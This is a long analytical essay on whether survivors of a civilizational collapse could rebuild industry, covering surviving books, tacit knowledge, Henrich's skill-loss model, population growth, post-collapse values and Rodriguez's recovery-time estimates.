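Damp, insects and fire shorten all of these lifespans. Digital records would probably be lost first, since the drive or computer needed to read them may fail before the data do.

Enough books would survive almost any catastrophe. Rodriguez estimates that the world has 2.6 million libraries. About 900,000 of them are in countries without nuclear weapons, and 700,000 of those are in countries that also have no nuclear-armed allies. She also counts about 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would be unlikely to take part in a nuclear war. She thinks books and microfilm could last for centuries in a dry climate.

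The figure of 80,000 is a high estimate, because it counts libraries across whole countries, and many of them may be in the damp parts. Most of the world's libraries are in schools, and some are little more than a shelf. Even if only one in a thousand still held readable textbooks on biology, chemistry and farming, survivors would have 80 places to start from.

Survivors would have several decades to copy the books they needed before the cheap paper crumbled. A thousand useful books of 300 pages each come to 300,000 pages. At five pages a day each, twenty people could copy them by hand in about ten years, and a simple printing press would be much faster. The greater danger is that nobody would bother to copy them. Farmers with more urgent work might stop teaching their children to read, as the Greeks did after the Mycenaean palaces fell. They might also burn the books to keep warm.

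James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted to preserve knowledge in advance of a collapse, according to an account from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* that Rodriguez reproduces. Conant watched the first atomic test in 1945, and when the flash lasted longer than he expected, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. After the war he asked Harvard's chief librarian, Keyes Metcalf, about selecting the printed works that would preserve the record of civilization, microfilming them, and burying about ten copies around the country. Metcalf drew up a rough plan for 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. At around a thousand pages a reel, each copy would have filled 250,000 reels.

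They dropped the plan because news of it might have caused a panic, and because they thought libraries in university towns would probably survive anyway, since nobody was likely to bomb them. Metcalf later worked to build up large collections at universities in the southern hemisphere, perhaps with Conant's request in mind.

Other people have since built such archives. German archivists have been storing microfilm in steel barrels in a disused mine near Freiburg since the 1970s, but most of it reproduces historical documents rather than practical instructions, such as how to make soap. An archive in a former coal mine on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen keeps data on long-lasting film, including a large collection of computer code that is useless without a computer. The Manual for Civilization, which Long Now started, is closer to what survivors would want, because its organizers choose books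 that would help sustain or rebuild civilization. However, they keep it in a bar in San Francisco, where a major earthquake is expected. Ordinary school textbooks in thousands of towns would probably do more good than a vault, which helps only people who know about it and can get there.

### Objects that survivors could copy

A single object can save generations of work. Rodriguez gives the example of the precision screw. A lathe cuts an accurate thread by using a long lead screw to move the cutting tool steadily along the turning metal, so making a precise screw normally requires an existing one. Toolmakers needed 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement to produce the first precision screws. Survivors could use a lead screw from an abandoned workshop to cut many more.

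People can't always work out how to make something by looking at a finished example. Rodriguez finds it troubling that people mostly lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824, although the Pantheon and the Colosseum stood in Rome the whole time. They also had a written recipe, because medieval scribes kept copying a book in which the Roman architect Vitruvius described mixing lime with volcanic ash from near Naples so that it would harden under water. The recipe may have been incomplete. Vitruvius wrote of lime already slaked with water, but chemists who analyzed Roman concrete in 2023 concluded that builders had often added quicklime directly, which makes the mixture very hot and changes how it sets.

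But ignorance was only part of the reason. Medieval builders never stopped using lime mortar, and they built cathedrals out of stone, but they had no state that ordered huge harbors and baths and could ship ash to the sites. Alexander Rose made a similar point when he was director of Long Now, arguing that aqueducts are worthless without a society to maintain them. Roman concrete is therefore better evidence that people lose a technique when they have little use for it than that they can't copy what they see. The year 1824 is also a little misleading, because the Portland cement that an English bricklayer patented that year is a different material, and engineers had already been making mortar that set under water for decades.

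Rodriguez's other example is harder to explain by a lack of demand. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers published *The Disappearance of Useful Arts*, about Pacific islanders who had lost skills they seemed to need. Henrich (2004) summarizes the cases in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. The people of the Torres Islands, in the far north of Vanuatu, must have arrived in seaworthy canoes. By the early twentieth century, though they had plenty of wood, they had only crude bamboo catamarans, which were useless for fishing and too flimsy to leave the island group. People in the neighboring Banks Islands also went without canoes for a time. By the mid-nineteenth century those on the largest island had begun to build them again, but badly.

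Rodriguez says the Torres Islanders lost the skill of building canoes despite having examples to look at. But wooden canoes rot, so after a generation or two the islanders may not have had a good one left to copy. Rivers suspected that only a few specialists had known how to build canoes and that the craft sometimes ended when they died. The Banks Islanders' slow progress suggests that people who know exactly what they want to build can still take generations to build it well.

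### Skills that nobody wrote down

The canoe builders' skill was tacit knowledge, which people pass on mainly by practice and demonstration. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied this kind of knowledge in the design of nuclear weapons. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition, "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". In a 1995 paper, they argued that if designing a bomb depends on such knowledge, then nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented. Once the last experienced designers had died, anyone who wanted a bomb would have to rediscover much of what those designers had known, even with access to the published physics.

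According to an article in The Independent, the physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, expected that the hard part would be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

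Later bomb programs suggest that a lack of tacit knowledge slows people down more often than it stops them. Although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, Britain took more than five years, from January 1947 to October 1952, to build and test its own bomb, compared with about three for the Manhattan Project. Britain also had much less money, so not all of the delay came from missing skills. Britain, France and China all succeeded within a decade or so, but each had a government that could put thousands of engineers on the problem, which a town of 10,000 survivors could not do.

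The United States had trouble even repeating its own work. Fogbank is a secret material used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine missiles. A plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. About a decade later the government decided to refurbish the warheads and needed more Fogbank. But it had kept few records of how to make it, and almost everyone who knew how had retired or left. Workers built a new plant, followed the old method as well as they could, and produced material that wasn't good enough.

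Engineers eventually traced the problem to an impurity in one of the original ingredients. The finished material needed it, but modern cleaning removed it. Nobody had known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect records and a full staff of veterans might not have helped. The problem delayed the refurbishment by about a year and cost $69 million. Fogbank shows that a process can work for reasons its operators don't understand, and then fail when a supplier changes something. Survivors would often run into this because their ores, fuels and clays would come from new places.

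The designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials, smelting his own ore, and according to Long Now it worked for a total of thirty seconds. He could consult books and experts, but he had no experience in the many trades needed to make one. Kevin Kelly, a Long Now board member, adds that tools depend on one another, because it takes a hammer to make a saw and a saw to make a hammer. Survivors would be better off than Thwaites here, because they could start with salvaged hammers and saws.

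This kind of forgetting is useful to people who want nuclear disarmament to last. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of permanently dismantling a weapons complex, along with dismantling its materials and institutions. After a collapse, tacit knowledge of medicine and machine building would erode in the same way, without anyone intending it.

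### Henrich's model of fading skills

Even a skill that people still practice can decline if too few of them learn it. Henrich, an anthropologist, built a model of how this could happen. Suppose that everyone in each generation who learns to make fishhooks copies the best fishhook maker of the generation before. Most of them turn out worse than their teacher. A few turn out better, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. The average level of skill then changes in each generation by

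Δ*z̄* = −*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)

where

- *z̄* is the average skill, and Δ*z̄* is its change from one generation to the next;
- *α* is how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, which is larger for skills that are harder to copy;
- *β* is how widely the learners' results vary;
- *N* is the number of learners who are in contact with one another;
- ln *N* is the natural logarithm of *N*;
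- *ε* is a constant, about 0.577, that comes from the lopsided bell curve Henrich used for the learners' results.

The formula compares two gaps. In a group of *N* learners, the best one is on average *β* ln *N* above the group's average. The next generation copies that person and on average falls *α* − *βε* short. Skill improves if the first gap is larger than the second, and fades if it is smaller. The two gaps are equal when the number of learners is

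*N** = *e*^(*α*/*β* − *ε*)

which is the critical population size. *Model 9*, an online tutorial on Henrich's model, compares an easier skill for which *α*/*β* is 7 with a harder one for which it is 9. The critical number works out at about 616 learners for the easier skill and 4,550 for the harder one. With *β* set to 1, the average skill changes as follows in each generation:

| Learners in contact | Easier skill (*α* = 7) | Harder skill (*α* = 9) |
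|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | +2.09 | +0.09 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −1.52 |
| 100 | −1.82 | −3.82 |

If the number of learners fell from 5,000 to 1,000, people would keep improving at the easier skill but gradually lose the harder one. The number of learners, *N*, is much smaller than the population. Henrich estimated that a population of 4,000 would include only 800 to 1,000 learners of a given skill, because he excluded children and assumed that men and women learned different skills. By the same reasoning, an isolated group of 10,000 survivors would have about 2,500 learners of a skill that half the adults practiced, and perhaps 20 of a specialized trade such as making lenses.

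Books and surviving objects could greatly reduce the number of learners needed, because *N** depends exponentially on *α*/*β*. If a clear manual and a good example to copy reduced the ratio from 9 to 7, about one seventh as many learners would be enough. Henrich's model describes people who could learn only from each other, so it probably overestimates how much knowledge literate survivors would lose.

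### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich designed the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By Henrich's account, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items when Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including fishing nets, boomerangs and sewn cloaks.

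Some of the simplicity seems to have come from loss. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from later periods. Fish bones disappear from sites across the island by about 3,800 years ago. Stone tools got slightly better, as the model predicts for an easier skill. Some archaeologists explain the losses as sensible choices in a cold climate. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, had bows, barbed spears, nets and sewn clothing. There were at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

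Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute most of this. They say that bone points are the only kind of artifact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building bark canoes, which takes more skill. If so, they lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, the opposite of what the model predicts. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, but Henrich calls them crude rafts that women sometimes had to swim beside and pull. The evidence for fishing is also doubtful, since the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered.

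Critics, including the anthropologist Dwight Read (2006), also object that learners don't all copy the most skilled person in the population. Read argued, too, that Tasmanian groups were isolated from one another. Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, answered that assuming everyone copies the best person works against his own conclusion, because skills would fade even faster if people had trouble finding the best teacher. He also argued that the groups were in contact, since hunting with dogs spread quickly across the island after Europeans brought dogs there, and people carried stone from one quarry at least 80 kilometers.

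Vaesen and colleagues pressed the objection further with simulations in which population size makes no difference to skill if children copy only their parents, or if everyone copies the most common method. They also point out that people can make up for losing their best teachers by practicing more. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people usually learn from their parents first, and then copy someone else only if they see that person doing better. If a fraction *p* of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents, the whole formula is multiplied by *p*, so skills improve or fade more slowly but the critical population size stays the same. At least some survivors would probably copy the best, since they would have strong reasons to seek out a good blacksmith. They would have trouble, though, reaching one who lived 200 kilometers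 away.

Comparisons between societies give the model mixed support. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside other possible influences on the complexity of people's tools. Only two found that population size mattered. Most of the others pointed to environmental risk, such as a food source failing. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes that Read also cited small populations that kept very complex technologies. Henrich and colleagues object that such studies often count only the members of one group, when they should count everyone the group learns from.

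The support comes mainly from studies of people who produce their own food, who are also the most similar to survivors of a collapse. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues compared 40 farming and herding groups in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. But larger societies also tend to have more specialists, and Vaesen and colleagues suggest that a full-time blacksmith may be better simply from practice.

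Experiments don't settle the matter either. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger groups were better at keeping or improving a skill, but *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports one with the opposite result. Participants made paper planes after seeing the planes of one, two or four earlier participants. Over successive generations, flight distances improved only among those who had seen one person's planes, possibly because the others had too much to remember. Most tasks that fit into a laboratory session, including folding paper planes, are poor stand-ins for a seven-year apprenticeship.

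The idea that skills weaken when few people practice them seems sound, but we can't use the model's numbers to predict what survivors would lose, because nobody has measured *α* or *β* for welding or surgery. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) also found that population size matters much less if a complex technology is defined as one whose parts depend heavily on each other, which is a fair description of most machines.

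Specialization is probably a bigger danger for a modern society than low numbers alone. Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023), in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, modeled populations that divide their knowledge among specialized groups. Such populations can hold more knowledge in total, but they lose it more easily when their numbers fall, because only a few people know each part. If 3,000 people worldwide know how to make a certain kind of bearing and 99% of humanity dies, about 30 of them will be left. They will be scattered over several continents, occupied with more urgent needs and unable to find each other.

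### What survivors would not have to rediscover

Some of the most valuable knowledge takes almost no skill to use, and germ theory is the best example. Britain industrialized without it, and in the 1840s life expectancy at birth in Manchester and Liverpool was under 30 years. Survivors who knew that invisible organisms cause disease would boil their water, dig latrines away from wells and wash their hands. They could also treat severe diarrhea, historically one of the main causes of death, with a drink of clean water, sugar and a little salt. Parents can teach these rules to children without books, and the rules would still work if people forgot the reasons for them.

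Crop science would be nearly as useful. Farmers in the eighteenth century knew that clover improved a field, but nobody showed until the 1880s that bacteria in the roots of such plants take nitrogen from the air. A survivor with a school textbook could choose crops that add nitrogen to the soil. Rodriguez worries about what she calls a food productivity trap, in which people who grow barely enough to live on can't risk part of a harvest to test a new method. A reliable book reduces the risk because someone else has already tested the method. She estimates that well-run farming at the level of the British agricultural revolution would let one farm worker feed five other people, who could then do something else.

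Survivors would also know which things are possible, an advantage that David Manheim pointed to. That would help them make penicillin, though it wouldn't be enough. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made the drug in useful amounts until the 1940s. Survivors would know from the start that the mold, which is common on spoiled food, was worth pursuing. They would still have to find a strain that produced enough of the drug, keep other microbes out of the tanks, and extract the drug without destroying it. Even with books describing what to aim for, they would probably ruin many batches before they succeeded.

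Much of industry would be like penicillin in this way. People can read what temperature a furnace should reach, but they need experience to judge it from the color of the flame, or to tell good iron from bad before it goes into a boiler. The same goes for making lenses, blowing laboratory glass, grinding flat metal surfaces and performing surgery. Rodriguez thinks survivors could easily learn what they most need from books, and probably much advanced science too, but she expects small populations to lose tacit skills until their numbers recover. Her forecast therefore assumes only a modest speed-up from surviving books. That seems about right for the machine trades, where people would have to repeat many of the old mistakes, but it may be too cautious for public health, where people mostly need to know what to do.

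## Would survivors rebuild, and what kind of society would they build?

Survivors would almost certainly try to rebuild, and their numbers could recover within a few centuries if they grew enough food. It is much harder to predict how they would govern themselves or treat one another.

If a catastrophe killed 99% of humanity, 80 million people would remain, about as many as lived in 2500 BCE, according to A Happier World. At a steady annual growth rate *g*, the population would take ln(100) / ln(1 + *g*) years to grow a hundredfold and return to its former size.

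| Growth per year | Years from 80 million to 800 million | Years from 80 million to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| 1% | 230 | 460 |
| 2.5% | 90 | 190 |

The slowest rate is close to the historical average, since humanity took about 4,500 years to grow from 80 million to 8 billion. But industry doesn't require 8 billion people. The world had only about 800 million in the mid-eighteenth century, when British industry was getting started, and a catastrophe that killed 90% of humanity would leave about that many survivors.

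Population growth of 1% or more a year looks realistic while land is plentiful. The population of Britain's North American colonies doubled about every 25 years in the eighteenth century, partly through immigration. Unlike the colonists, survivors would know about germs, but Rodriguez expects childbirth to become a leading cause of death again, and people living close to their animals might catch more diseases from them. On balance, she thinks population growth would make a second industrialization 1.1 to 3 times as fast as the first.

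A commenter on her draft worries that survivors might have too few children to replace themselves, as people in many rich countries already do. Another replies that the problem would correct itself, because children from large families would make up more of each new generation. Factory-made contraceptives would also run out, and children are useful on a farm.

### The food trap

At 1% growth a year, 80 million survivors would become a billion in about 250 years. The world's farms fed roughly a billion people in 1800. Once people had settled all the good land again, the population could grow only as fast as farmers improved their methods, which for most of history was very slowly.

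In Rodriguez's food productivity trap, poor farming methods limit the population, and a smaller population has fewer new ideas. People also need spare food to risk testing those ideas. Suppose a family needs 1,000 kilograms of grain a year and harvests 1,100. A new kind of seed would yield 50% more in four years out of five and nothing in the fifth. The average harvest would rise to 1,320 kilograms, but a family that planted its whole field with the new seed would have a one-in-five chance of starving each year. Even if it tried the seed on only a tenth of the field, a failure would leave it with 990 kilograms, 10 fewer than it needs. A family that harvested 1,500 kilograms could run the same trial and still have 1,350 in a bad year.

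Survivors would therefore be freest to experiment in the first century or two, while they could choose the best land and still had a surplus. After that, escaping the trap would require output to grow faster than the population for a long time. A commenter on Rodriguez's draft points out that expensive fuel and minerals could hold growth below that threshold indefinitely, rather than just delay industry. The same commenter says survivors could also get stuck if a persistent disease made it too dangerous to live close together, or if the catastrophe destroyed the grass family, which includes wheat, rice and maize. Of the early farming civilizations, only the one in the Andes could have managed without grasses.

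Survivors could also have fewer children to keep their population below what the land could feed. People in northwestern Europe did this to some extent before industrialization by marrying late.

### Would institutions and the habit of inquiry last?

Rodriguez expects surviving institutions and values, such as property rights, dependable courts and respect for the scientific method, to speed up recovery more than anything else. She expects them to make it five to ten times faster, while surviving knowledge would at most double its speed. She argues that tools go out of date within decades, while many customs have lasted for centuries, often through religion, and that modern Western governments look a lot like early Roman ones.

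The Roman example is weaker evidence that customs last than it seems, because people revived some Roman institutions after a long gap. They did so because they still had the texts and had found a use for them. Lawyers in western Europe hardly used the Digest, the main collection of Roman legal writing, between about 600 and 1070. Then scholars in Bologna began teaching from it again. The founders of the United States took the idea of a senate largely from books about Rome. Customs in general also look more durable than they are, because we see the surviving ones and not the many that died out.

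Attitudes can last without anyone reviving them. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared German towns where people had murdered Jews during the Black Death with towns where they had not. Nearly 600 years later, the first group had more attacks on Jews in the 1920s and gave the Nazis more votes. The link was weaker in towns with a lot of long-distance trade. This is good evidence that values can outlast a catastrophe, but what lasted here was hatred of Jews, and survivors would pass on harmful attitudes as well as good ones.

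Science may be more fragile than laws or prejudices. In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Nick Beckstead suggests that science needs enough scientists with tacit knowledge of how to do original research, students who can learn from them, inventors who can apply the results, and institutions that fund them. Relatively few regions are strong in innovative science. He thinks that if a catastrophe hit those regions hardest, scientific progress might stall for decades or fall back to its pre-industrial pace.

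Beckstead asked historians whether modern progress had been inevitable. Joel Mokyr told him that Europe's scientific culture was unusual in its willingness to experiment and question authority, and that without it no country would ever have developed antibiotics or computers. David Christian thought that some very general features of industrialization, such as learning to use fossil fuels, were bound to appear once a species could pass on large amounts of knowledge. He pointed to four parts of the world that developed along similar lines despite having little contact. He also warned that many historians distrust claims of inevitability.

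If Mokyr is right, losing the scientific culture would be a disaster, but survivors would only have to keep it going, not invent it again. Australia, Brazil, India and South Africa have research universities, so a war centered on the northern powers would leave some scientists alive. The most basic part of the culture, experimenting, also needs no laboratory. A farmer can do it by planting two kinds of seed side by side and writing down the results. But survivors might go through a violent period first, and one commenter on Rodriguez's draft fears that others would kill or push aside the people most inclined to read books and rebuild.

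### Would survivors reject technology?

People who had lived through a nuclear war or an engineered plague might not want the technology back, and they might find a simpler life better. Rodriguez mentions James C. Scott's argument that most people in the first farming states lived shorter and worse lives than hunter-gatherers.

Rodriguez doubts that a rejection of technology would stop recovery, because every group of survivors would have to reject it and keep rejecting it until something wiped them out. People have never managed to ban a useful technology everywhere. Twenty-six countries ban genetically modified crops, while others grow them. Governments agreed to ban lasers that blind people permanently, so weapons makers developed ones that blind them temporarily. A ban on one source of energy would leave the others, so survivors would have to avoid nearly all advanced technology to prevent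 recovery. Forcing the whole world to comply would take modern weapons and surveillance. She concludes that rejection would slow recovery by a tenth at most.

Some arithmetic supports her on whether a ban could last, but less so on how much it could slow things down. Suppose each independent group has a 1% chance per century of abandoning the ban. With 100 groups, the chance that all of them keep it for 1,000 years is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. With ten groups the chance is 37%, and with a single world government it is 90%. Even that government would have only a 1 in 23,000 chance of keeping the ban for 100,000 years. But with ten groups, it would take about 1,000 years on average for the first to abandon the ban, which is far more than a minor delay.

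Japan comes close to a real test. From the 1630s its government forbade people to travel abroad, restricted large ships and kept gunmaking under tight control. Japan grew to about 30 million people and kept most of these rules for two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853. Outsiders ended the policy, as Rodriguez's argument would predict. After a global collapse, though, nobody would have warships until some group had rebuilt enough industry to make them.

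Rulers would have a strong motive to rebuild technology. A commenter on Rodriguez's draft observes that ancient governments spent their wealth on monuments because they didn't know what inventors could do for them, whereas rulers after a collapse would know that cannons and bombers were possible. A group that refused technology could still compete through population growth. The Amish, who reject many modern devices, double their population about every 20 years, but they are protected by a state that doesn't share their views.

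Rodriguez's argument also assumes that a group willing to industrialize would be able to. One village can build a watermill whatever its neighbors think, but a railway needs mines, workshops and customers across a wide area. If most people within reach refused to take part, the willing minority might be too small to succeed. Such widespread refusal seems more likely than a worldwide ban, and it would need no enforcement.

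### The values of a recovered world

The researcher Haydn Belfield thinks it is possible but unlikely that a collapse would cause extinction or be irreversible. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, because they might be much worse for future progress than today's. He makes this case in "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), edited by Miguel Centeno and three colleagues, and summarized it in a comment on A Happier World's video.

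The values survivors hold might matter more than the risk that they never recover. Suppose they have a 95% chance of recovering, and that the recovered world's future would be 10% less valuable than ours would have been because its values were worse. The risk of never recovering then lowers the expected value of the future by 5%, while the worse values lower it by 9.5% (95% of 10%). The more confident we are that survivors would recover, the more their values matter. If the recovered world would be better than ours, the second figure becomes a gain.

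The calculation assumes that the difference would last, although values have always changed. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that they changed partly because rulers died, couldn't determine what the next generation believed, and had rivals abroad. Technology might remove those limits, for example by greatly extending lives or letting parents choose their children's preferences. The values that prevailed at that point could then last indefinitely. Beckstead describes a related danger, in which an authoritarian regime takes root while the world is weak and later uses advanced technology to make its power permanent.

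#### How lucky are our present values?

MacAskill writes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that the amount of democracy in the world today is "fairly contingent" and higher than we should expect if history ran again. He also expects people after a catastrophe to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open-minded. His book *What We Owe the Future* makes a similar argument about slavery. Slavery had existed in most large societies for thousands of years, and he thinks abolition depended heavily on a campaign begun by a small number of Quakers. If so, slavery could plausibly have survived in an industrial world.

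Aldred (2022), in *Odds of recovering values after collapse*, asked forum readers to imagine 100 worlds that lose 90% of their people and then fully regain their technology, and to estimate in how many of them values would end up worse, similar or better than before. Answers for "worse" ranged from 33 to 69, and for "better" from 1 to 55. Readers disagreed partly about how lucky we have been. One argument is that our values are an average result of the past 3,000 years, so survivors, who would start with better values than people had in 1000 BCE, should end up with better values than ours. The opposing argument is that we have been unusually lucky, perhaps among the top tenth of possible histories, so starting again would probably turn out worse.

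Both arguments treat a collapse too much like a fresh start. Survivors would remember that women had voted and that slavery had been illegal, and the German evidence suggests that attitudes can last for centuries. The comparison also depends on whose standards we use. Aldred counts democracy, individualism, equality and secularism as good, and many people alive today would object to at least one of them.

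#### Would democracy survive?

In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) replies in detail to Beckstead and MacAskill. After a nuclear winter, the least damaged places would probably include Australia, New Zealand, Iceland and southern South America, which are unusually democratic. This is a good answer to the fear that a nuclear war would destroy democracies in particular, but it doesn't apply to a pandemic, which might spread everywhere.

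OscarD also had an AI model rate 74 past civilizations and found about four independent origins of democracy: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois, and Tlaxcala in Mexico. OscarD infers that if a collapse left more than a few dozen independent states, at least one would probably develop some democratic features. The evidence is weak, as OscarD acknowledges. Athens had slaves and gave women no vote, so democracy in this sense is far from democracy as we know it.

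OscarD argues that how the first society to industrialize again governs itself matters most, because that society could go on to dominate the others. The history of industrialization makes it doubtful that this society would be a democracy, even though open political institutions seem to help economies grow over the long run. Only a small minority of British adults could vote during the Industrial Revolution, and Germany, the Soviet Union and China all industrialized under authoritarian governments. Those three countries relied largely on copying existing technology, as survivors would, and democracy may help less with that than with invention.

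MacAskill's prediction about trust has better support. In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011), the economists Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon used surveys taken more than a century after the slave raids ended. They found that Africans whose ancestors lost the most people to the raids trusted their relatives, neighbors and local governments less. A collapse in which neighbors robbed each other for food might also reduce trust for generations. OscarD expects ruthless people to do well at first, but thinks cooperative communities would survive better over the following years. Jehn's *Democratic resilience* gives this some support, concluding that past societies coped better when more people took part in decisions.

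#### Could a second attempt turn out better?

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* raises the possibility that a maturing civilization would again become fairly humane and peaceful, because compromise benefits everyone involved. Survivors might also learn from the disaster and prepare better for the next one. Or a collapse might set back industry more than moral progress, so people would be wiser by the time they regained dangerous technology.

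Beckstead expects the harm to outweigh these possible benefits. He says people learn narrow lessons from disasters, as when the 1918 flu pandemic made them take pandemics, but not nuclear weapons, more seriously. A commenter objects that a disaster caused by countries failing to cooperate might teach a broader lesson. Beckstead answers that many wars have had that cause and have done little to help countries cooperate on climate change. The two world wars suggest that even a narrow lesson can take more than one disaster to learn. Governments founded the League of Nations after the first war to prevent another, but the second began 20 years later.

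Another of Beckstead's readers brings up the Black Death, after which serfdom faded in western Europe because workers were scarce and could demand better terms. Workers were also scarce farther east, but over the next few centuries landlords in Poland, Russia and eastern Germany forced peasants to stay on their estates. The economist Evsey Domar explained why in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970). If land is plentiful, free peasants can farm for themselves, so landlords can get them to work only by taking away their freedom. A global collapse would make land plentiful, which would give strong leaders the same reason to force people to work. Survivors would be better able to resist if they had weapons, allies and somewhere else to go.

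## How long would recovery take, and how likely is it?

Estimates of how long survivors would take to rebuild industry range from about 100 years to more than 30,000. Rodriguez puts the chance that they would ever rebuild it between 97% and 99.99%, but this assumes that recovery is possible. All of these figures come from a handful of people, most of them writing on blogs and forums. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* warns that there has been very little research on the topic, "so this could all be mistaken".

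### The wait for a second industrial revolution

Rodriguez expects survivors to be farming again within years, so her clock starts with farming and stops when industry appears. She treats the time between the two as random, with the same small chance that industry will begin in every year. If the average wait is *T* years, the chance that industry appears within *t* years is

1 − e^(−*t*/*T*).

She uses two values of *T*. Her best guess is 10,000 years, which means that if we could rerun history many times, industry would appear between 500 and 30,000 years after farming in 90% of the reruns. Her pessimistic value, in case Britain's industrial revolution was a lucky accident, is 90,000 years, with a range of 4,400 to 280,000.

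Rodriguez chose these averages by asking how often, if history were re-run, industry would have appeared by the time it really did. She says 50% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. The pessimistic figure is about right, because an average of 90,000 years gives a 10.5% chance of industry within 10,000 years. But an average of 10,000 years gives a 63% chance, not 50%, which would require an average of about 14,400 years.

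That slip matters much less than the choice between 10,000 and 90,000, which we can't settle from history because industry has only begun once. The constant yearly chance is also a strong assumption, because it implies that a society with 5,000 years of mining and metalworking is no closer to industry than one that has just planted its first crop.

### Speeding up the second attempt

Survivors would have many things that the first farmers lacked, so Rodriguez shortens her estimate of the recovery time. She judges how much each difference would multiply the speed of progress, where a number below 1 means slower progress.

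| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Scarcer natural resources, but useful objects left behind | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Rejection of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All five multiplied together | 2.7 to 90 times |

She rounds the total to between 3 and 90 times. (A footnote describes adding the numbers, but that would give about 9 to 18.) Dividing the two average waits by her rounded total gives 100 to 3,700 years in her best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in her pessimistic one.

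Most of the speed-up comes from institutions, and Rodriguez calls her view of them very speculative. Without them, the total speed-up would be only 0.5 to 9 times, and at the low end a second industrial revolution might take almost twice as long as the first. The best-case estimate would become 1,100 to 18,000 years, and the pessimistic estimate 10,000 to 165,000 years.

It's also doubtful that the same speed-up should apply to both cases. If industry is rare because few societies have had dependable courts and a habit of experiment, survivors who kept those would skip most of the wait, and a tenfold speed-up might be too low an estimate. But if industry is rare because few places have high wages and coal beside navigable water, good courts would help much less.

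### A race against natural extinction

In Rodriguez's model, recovery fails only if something like an asteroid or a supervolcano wipes people out first. Call the yearly chance of natural extinction *λ*. Industry appears at an average rate of 1/*T* per year, so the chance that it comes before extinction is its share of the two rates combined:

*P* = (1/*T*) / (1/*T* + *λ*) = 1/(1 + *λT*).

Rodriguez gives only her results, but this formula reproduces them. If *T* is 10,000 years and *λ* is 1 in 14,000, then *λT* is 0.71 and *P* is 58%. If survivors progress three times as fast, *T* is 3,333 years and *P* is 81%. The table below covers the rest of her cases and adds a middle column she left out.

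| Average wait | How Rodriguez gets it | *λ* = 1 in 14,000 | *λ* = 1 in 87,000 | *λ* = 1 in 870,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 years | Farming and industry both take as long as the first time | 4.5% | 22% | 74% |
| 30,000 years | Pessimistic wait, 3 times faster | 32% | 74% | 97% |
| 10,000 years | Best-guess wait, no speed-up | 58% | 90% | 99% |
| 3,333 years | Best-guess wait, 3 times faster | 81% | 96% | 99.6% |
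| 1,000 years | Pessimistic wait, 90 times faster | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 111 years | Best-guess wait, 90 times faster | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

Her headline range of 97% to 99.99% comes from the last column.

The extinction rates come from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019), which calculates how high the natural rate could be, given that our species has already lasted at least 200,000 years. It concludes that the rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. Humans would have had about a 1 in 1.6 million chance of lasting this long at the first rate and a 10% chance at the second. The figure of 1 in 870,000 is a similar limit based on the roughly two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed.

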